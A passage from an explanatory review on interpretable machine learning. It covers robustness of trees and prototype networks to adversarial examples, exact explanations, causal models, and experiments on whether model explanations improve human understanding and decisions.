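where γ is the margin. The weighted average of the features' agreement with the label is then at least γ, so at least one feature must agree that well on its own (or disagree that well, which is just as useful). If all the features are yes-or-no answers, a single question about that feature gives the right label at least 1/2 + γ/2 of the time, or 65 percent for a margin of 0.3. The same argument applies within each branch, so the tree can keep improving without asking about every feature. An attack with an L∞ budget of r can lower the sum by at most r, so some margin remains as long as r is smaller than γ.

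When the classes aren't separated, a developer can delete the fewest cases needed to separate them and train on the remaining cases. Vos and Verwer point out that an ordinary learning algorithm can still put a threshold too close to those remaining cases. Cases like the deleted ones will also still occur, and the finished model will get some of them wrong.

### Explanations that guarantee the answer

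Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proved an exact link between explanations and attacks in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019). They define an explanation as a set of feature values that guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other features take. A counterexample, which is an input that gets a different output, must change at least one feature in every explanation, because any explanation left intact would guarantee the original output.

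Suppose a lender's tree uses three yes-or-no features:

1. Does the applicant have a steady income? If not, refuse.
2. Does the applicant have savings? If so, approve.
3. Does the applicant have a guarantor? If so, approve. Otherwise refuse.

For an applicant with income, savings and a guarantor, the shortest explanations for approval are {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}. The smallest changes that lead to a refusal are losing the income or losing both the savings and the guarantor. The smallest changes that reverse the decision are exactly the smallest sets that share at least one item with every explanation, so either list can be worked out from the other.

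These explanations can be shorter than the path through the tree. The path for an applicant with an income and a guarantor but no savings includes all three questions, yet {income, guarantor} is enough to guarantee approval. An explanation that repeated the whole path would include the lack of savings as part of the reason.

However, a model can have exact explanations without being robust, because the link concerns which features change, not by how much. If the first question were whether income is above 30,000, applicants earning 30,010 and 90,000 would get the same explanation, although a tiny change in income could reverse the decision only for the applicant earning 30,010.

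A program can find an explanation from which nothing more can be left out by starting with all the features and dropping them one at a time. After each drop it checks whether the output could now change, and if so it puts the feature back. With 100 features, this takes 100 checks. For a single tree each check is quick, since the program only has to look for a leaf with a different answer that fits the remaining values. For a forest, each check resembles proving robustness, and Gerlach and colleagues found that the time for such proofs grows steeply, probably exponentially, with the number and depth of the trees. They consider exact proofs generally possible for tree models but not for state-of-the-art neural networks. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva proposed guaranteeing the output only for changes within an attack budget, so that existing tools for proving robustness can do the checks.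 Those tools still limit the size of network the method can handle.

### Networks that compare inputs with typical examples

Prototype networks are a way to build explanations into a neural network. ProtoPNet, designed for images, compares parts of a picture with typical parts that it learned for each class. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, adapted the idea to tables of security data, such as measurements of a web page that might be a phishing site. Their network, XSEC, works like this:

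1. During training, it learns 10 prototypes for each class and a mask for each prototype. A mask is a list of zeros and ones that selects a few features.
2. For a new input, it applies each mask and turns the selected features into a short list of numbers.
3. It measures how close each list is to its prototype and predicts the class from these similarities alone.
4. To explain the prediction, it takes the best-matching prototypes of the predicted class and adds up their masks, weighted by similarity. The features with the highest totals are the explanation.

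The explanation shows which features the network compared with its prototypes, but not how it combined them, because step 2 uses an ordinary neural network.

XSEC averaged 97.3 percent clean accuracy over five security tasks, compared with 98.4 percent for ProtoPNet. The largest drop in accuracy was on phishing sites, where XSEC scored 93.9 percent and the best ordinary network scored 96.5 percent. XSEC explained the whole phishing test set in 1.4 seconds, while LIME took 18 seconds.

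Neither XSEC nor ProtoPNet resisted attacks well on the phishing data. The table gives the share of attacks that changed the predicted label, so lower is better:

| Attack and budget | XSEC | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.01 | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 14.7% | 38.2% |
| PGD, 0.3 | 52.2% | 84.2% |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 14.5% | 28.4% |
| FGSM, 0.3 | 47.0% | 41.5% |

Under PGD at the larger budgets, XSEC held up much better than ProtoPNet. Shreekumar and colleagues describe the two networks as similarly affected, which is true at the smallest budget. XSEC may have done better because its training limits how fast the numbers in step 2 can change with the input. ProtoPNet was also at a disadvantage because it looks for patterns among neighbouring features, and the order of columns in a table means little. The team didn't attack an ordinary network, so the experiment can't show whether prototypes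 make a network more or less robust.

A second attack tried to change the explanation without changing the prediction. On a scale where 1 means no change, the similarity between the old and new explanations was 0.75 for XSEC and 0.13 for LIME. Some of LIME's change was unrelated to the attack, because its explanations vary from run to run. When the team ran LIME twice on the same phishing data, the ten most important features overlapped by only 56 percent.

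### Attacks on concepts

Concept bottleneck models have the same weakness, because an ordinary network computes their concept scores. An attacker can alter an x-ray so that the network gives a high score for bone spurs that aren't there, and the readable second step will then compute a wrong grade from that score.

As with attribution maps, an attacker can also change the model's reasons without changing its answer. If bone spurs and a narrowed joint space have equal weights, raising one score by 0.4 and lowering the other by 0.4 leaves the grade unchanged. Sinha, Huai and colleagues developed attacks that add or remove concepts without changing the predicted label (*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, 2023). They found that a form of adversarial training made the models more resistant, so concept models seem to need the same defence as other networks.

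Concepts may help more with ordinary changes in the data than with adversarial attacks. When Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds of their bird photographs between training and testing, concept models made fewer mistakes than a standard network. A forest behind a bird can help a model predict its species but is of little use for predicting the shape of its beak.

### The case for causal models

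Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers could avoid many such trade-offs by modelling what causes what. They treat each demand on a model as a requirement that its behaviour stay the same under some kind of change, such as a move to a new setting for robustness or a change in a person's protected characteristics for fairness. Accuracy on a fixed dataset, however, rewards the use of any correlation. A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects, can show which correlations a developer should keep.

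They illustrate this with simulated data on whether patients return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects readmission through laboratory results, which the model is allowed to use, and through the type of insurance, which it is not. The records also contain patterns specific to each hospital that do not affect readmission. The causal model uses only the laboratory results and the identity of the hospital. It ranked first of five methods on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method that was given less information about the causes but trained on data from more hospitals ranked first on robustness.

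The simulation gives only weak support for the argument. The explainability score measures how much of a prediction comes from the approved features, and the causal model uses only those, so it automatically scores perfectly. Its lead in accuracy may come partly from information about which hospital treated each patient, which the other methods could only infer from the traces. The simulation measures robustness as accuracy at a new hospital and does not test the models against adversarial attacks. If a causal model has a threshold, a small change to a laboratory result can still push a patient across it.

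The main objection is that someone has to know the causal graph. Binkyte and colleagues gave their model the correct one, and they acknowledge that a wrong graph can make a model ignore information it should use. Experts may disagree about the arrows, and algorithms that learn them from data are sensitive to noise and rely on assumptions that the data often can't confirm. For photographs, a developer would first have to find meaningful variables to put in the graph.

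## Whether people understand more and decide better

The explainability score in the hospital simulation could be perfect even if nobody read the explanation. The same is true of most measures of explainability, such as the number of leaves in a tree, the number of connections in a circuit or the sharpness of a map. Researchers use these measures as stand-ins for human understanding but rarely check them. Under 1 percent of explainable AI papers validate explainability with humans, according to the title of a paper cited in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI advice.

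Tests with people also affect the accuracy side of the trade-off. If a model only advises a doctor or a loan officer, what matters is the accuracy of the final decisions:

p × k + (1 − p) × c

Here p is the model's accuracy, k is the share of its right answers that the person keeps, and c is the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. Suppose an opaque model is right 90 percent of the time, and people keep 98 percent of its right answers but correct only 10 percent of its wrong ones. The final decisions are 89.2 percent accurate. If a readable model is right only 88 percent of the time but lets people correct 40 percent of its mistakes, and they still keep 98 percent of its right answers, the final decisions are 91.0 percent accurate. If its explanations are so convincing that people correct none of its mistakes, accuracy falls to 86.2 percent.

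### Predicting a model's output

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four online experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear model. Some people got a model with two features and others a model with eight. Some saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. The two-feature model was

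price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The two models' rounded predictions were the same for all but one apartment, so differences in people's behaviour came almost entirely from how the models were presented.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were significantly better at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all the weights of the eight-feature model guessed worst. People followed the two-feature model with visible weights no more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden weights. They would have made better estimates by accepting the models' predictions.

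Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested the trade-off in two public-policy settings. They asked 168 people who work in schools about models that predict which students will fail, and 168 people who work in real estate about models that predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000. Each person used one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one random forest, with or without SHAP values. Participants had to predict the model's output for one case and name its most important feature overall.

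Neither task showed a significant difference between interpretable and opaque models. People in both rated the interpretable models as more confusing, and Bell and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded them. People had particular trouble with the trees. In the housing study, 71 of the 84 people who saw the linear model chose the same feature as the most important, but of the 76 who saw the tree, 30 chose one feature, 24 another and 20 a third. Many seem to have picked whichever feature was at the top of the tree or the end of a branch, although the instructions explained which features mattered most.

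These results don't show that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand. Each person did each task only once per model, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Everyone also saw a ranking of the features, so even the plain random forest came with an explanation. And a teacher can often predict the output without understanding the model, by judging whether a student with those grades is likely to fail.

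Bell and colleagues report that the best opaque model in the housing study beat the best interpretable one by 7 points on precision, the share of correct picks among the quarter of houses ranked highest. But that opaque model was a boosted ensemble that no participant used. The opaque model they did use, a random forest, had a precision of 78 percent, the same as the tree. In the education study, the random forest and the linear model both had a precision of 70 percent.

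Small changes to an explanation's format can matter as much as the type of model. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) asked 25 people how the hour of the day affects bicycle rentals. They answered more accurately when shown a separate curve for each condition than when shown a single curve plus heat maps, which EBMs use for pairs of features. Experience in machine learning didn't help people read the heat maps. But the study didn't balance the order of the two formats, so practice may account for some of the difference.

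*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested understanding with a task close to an attack, in which people tried to make a detector of fake hotel reviews less confident. Those who had seen the weights of a linear detector did this better than those who hadn't. With a detector built on BERT, an early transformer, popular explanations of single predictions gave no such advantage, but the weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT did. Because the test measures understanding by how well people can manipulate the model, an explanation that improves understanding could also help people who write fake reviews.

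### Catching a model's mistakes

A readable model can make up for lower accuracy only if people notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-feature model priced it at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 came from the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

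The model predicted a price of $1.19 million for an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms whose actual price was $649,000. People who had no model made better estimates than people who had one. Among those with a model, people who saw the weights did worse than people who didn't.

The third experiment asked people for their own estimates before they saw the model, and the harm from showing the weights disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model more, and showing the weights no longer made a significant difference. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. Developers can also add such a warning to an opaque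 model.

Yet the researchers had designed the test apartments by reading the weights, which made it obvious that the model overvalued bathrooms. Similarly, the team that traced the bracket-counting circuit used it to find inputs that made the model fail. Readability helped specialists who had time to look for flaws, even though it hindered people making one estimate after another.

### Advice that comes with reasons

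*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examined eight earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In all eight, the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. Anything that makes people agree with a stronger AI will raise their accuracy, so those studies couldn't show whether explanations helped people judge the advice.

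Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to classify beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition.

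On beer reviews, people alone were 82 percent accurate and the AI was 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw the words that led to the answer reached 88 percent. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. Even explanations written by a person, which the team included as an upper limit on quality, did not help significantly.

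The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Because the AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews, a 2-point gain in people's accuracy when it was right would cancel a 10.5-point loss when it was wrong. Total accuracy can therefore stay the same even when people become much worse at catching the AI's errors.

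Book reviews were an exception. Explanations improved accuracy there by 5 percent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious to people. The team also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less inclined to agree with doubtful advice but didn't significantly improve their decisions.

More recent experiments mostly agree. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) collected 6,400 decisions about census and student records. Explanations written by a language model changed how often people followed the AI but had no significant effect on their accuracy. People followed it more when the text was neutral or mildly persuasive than when they saw no explanation, while extreme persuasion seemed to discourage them from following it.

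In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles, first with only the AI's answer and then with an explanation too. When the AI was right, their accuracy was 64.8 percent before they saw the explanation and 62.0 percent after. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy stayed at 33.7 percent. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

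*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), however, reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that all three types of explanation tested for detecting deceptive text reliably improved people's decisions. It also estimated that, compared with seeing only the AI's prediction, ideal use of explanations could raise accuracy by roughly 10 percent on that task and by 15 percent on judging the sentiment of a text. Most of this potential gain would come from helping people use information in the text itself. But AI has often been far better than people at detecting deception, so part of the actual improvement could come from explanations simply persuading people to accept the AI's predictions.

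### When a weaker model leads to better decisions

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference.

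It mattered much more who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Most of the individual experiments below, which Vaccaro and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues describe, fit this pattern. The exception is the beer reviews, where the AI was only slightly better than people and the combination beat both:

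| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The bird result is the best evidence here that a weaker model can be worth having. The AI was 73 percent accurate, but people who used it made the right decision 90 percent of the time, which is better than an AI with 85 percent accuracy would have done alone. The same experiment also tested people on fake hotel reviews, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, but on that task, people using the AI were less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

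If so, the benefit came from the people's own skill rather than from a readable model. The experiment also doesn't show that reducing a model's accuracy would help, because a better bird classifier might have raised the 90 percent further. To test the trade-off directly, researchers would have to give one group a readable model and another a more accurate opaque one, then compare the groups' final decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues kept the predictions the same, while Bell and colleagues used different models but didn't ask participants to make decisions.

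Newer evidence is slightly more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, the improvement over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

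However, the analysis of explanations is exploratory, and the experiments that included them may have differed in other ways from those that didn't. People who accept a stronger AI's answers without understanding them will also do better than people working alone, so that comparison can't show whether people understood the AI or deferred to it. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

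### Maps from robust networks

Adversarial training is supposed to help people mainly by making attribution maps clearer, but in several experiments even good maps have helped participants little. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that maps helped people notice some of the features a network responds to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

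Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, asked people to choose between models and to predict how a model would respond to a changed image. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps didn't significantly improve their performance. Neither did an artificial map that the researchers designed to be simple and to point strongly to the answer. If a nearly ideal map doesn't help with these tasks, making a real network's map sharper probably won't either. People did, however, describe the models more accurately when they had maps.

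*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021) reported a more positive result with unaltered photographs that fool networks. Saliency maps helped people predict the network's mistakes about four times as much as example images did. But the study's regression implies that the maps also made people worse at predicting when the network would be right. On ordinary photographs, the two effects were almost the same size (0.72 and −0.70 on the regression's scale). The maps may have made people more suspicious of the network in general, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

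*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) tested maps from robust networks with six radiologists. They rated gradient maps for 300 medical images on a scale from 0 (unrelated to the disease) to 5 (clearly pointing to it).

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, dual batch norm |
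|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The network in the last column had separate batch norm layers, which rescale its internal activity, for ordinary and attacked images, but used the same weights for both everywhere else. Training on random noise instead of attacks helped less. One radiologist gave the X-ray maps from noise training an average rating of at most 1.35, compared with 2.14 for those from adversarial training.

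Dual batch norm also removed the usual loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Han and colleagues found no significant difference from ordinary training on their main test sets, although the network did slightly worse on some conditions in X-rays from another institution. They attribute the preserved accuracy to the layers for unaltered images and the robustness to the layers for attacked ones. But a hospital doesn't know which images someone has altered, so it can't choose the right layers for each image and may not get both benefits.

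Radiologists rated the robust networks' maps much more relevant, though even the best average was only about halfway up the scale. The ratings don't show that the maps were faithful or that anyone made a better diagnosis, which Han and colleagues leave to future work. Bhusal and colleagues also relied on opinions. They asked 65 graduate students to rate whether each map from an ordinary or adversarially trained network gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

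Such opinions can be a poor guide to performance. In the beer review experiment, 70 percent of people found the AI helpful when it highlighted phrases that a person had chosen, compared with 57 percent when it showed only its confidence. The highlights did not significantly improve their decisions. A clearer map could also make a radiologist more willing to accept a wrong diagnosis, especially if the map highlights a plausible part of the lung.
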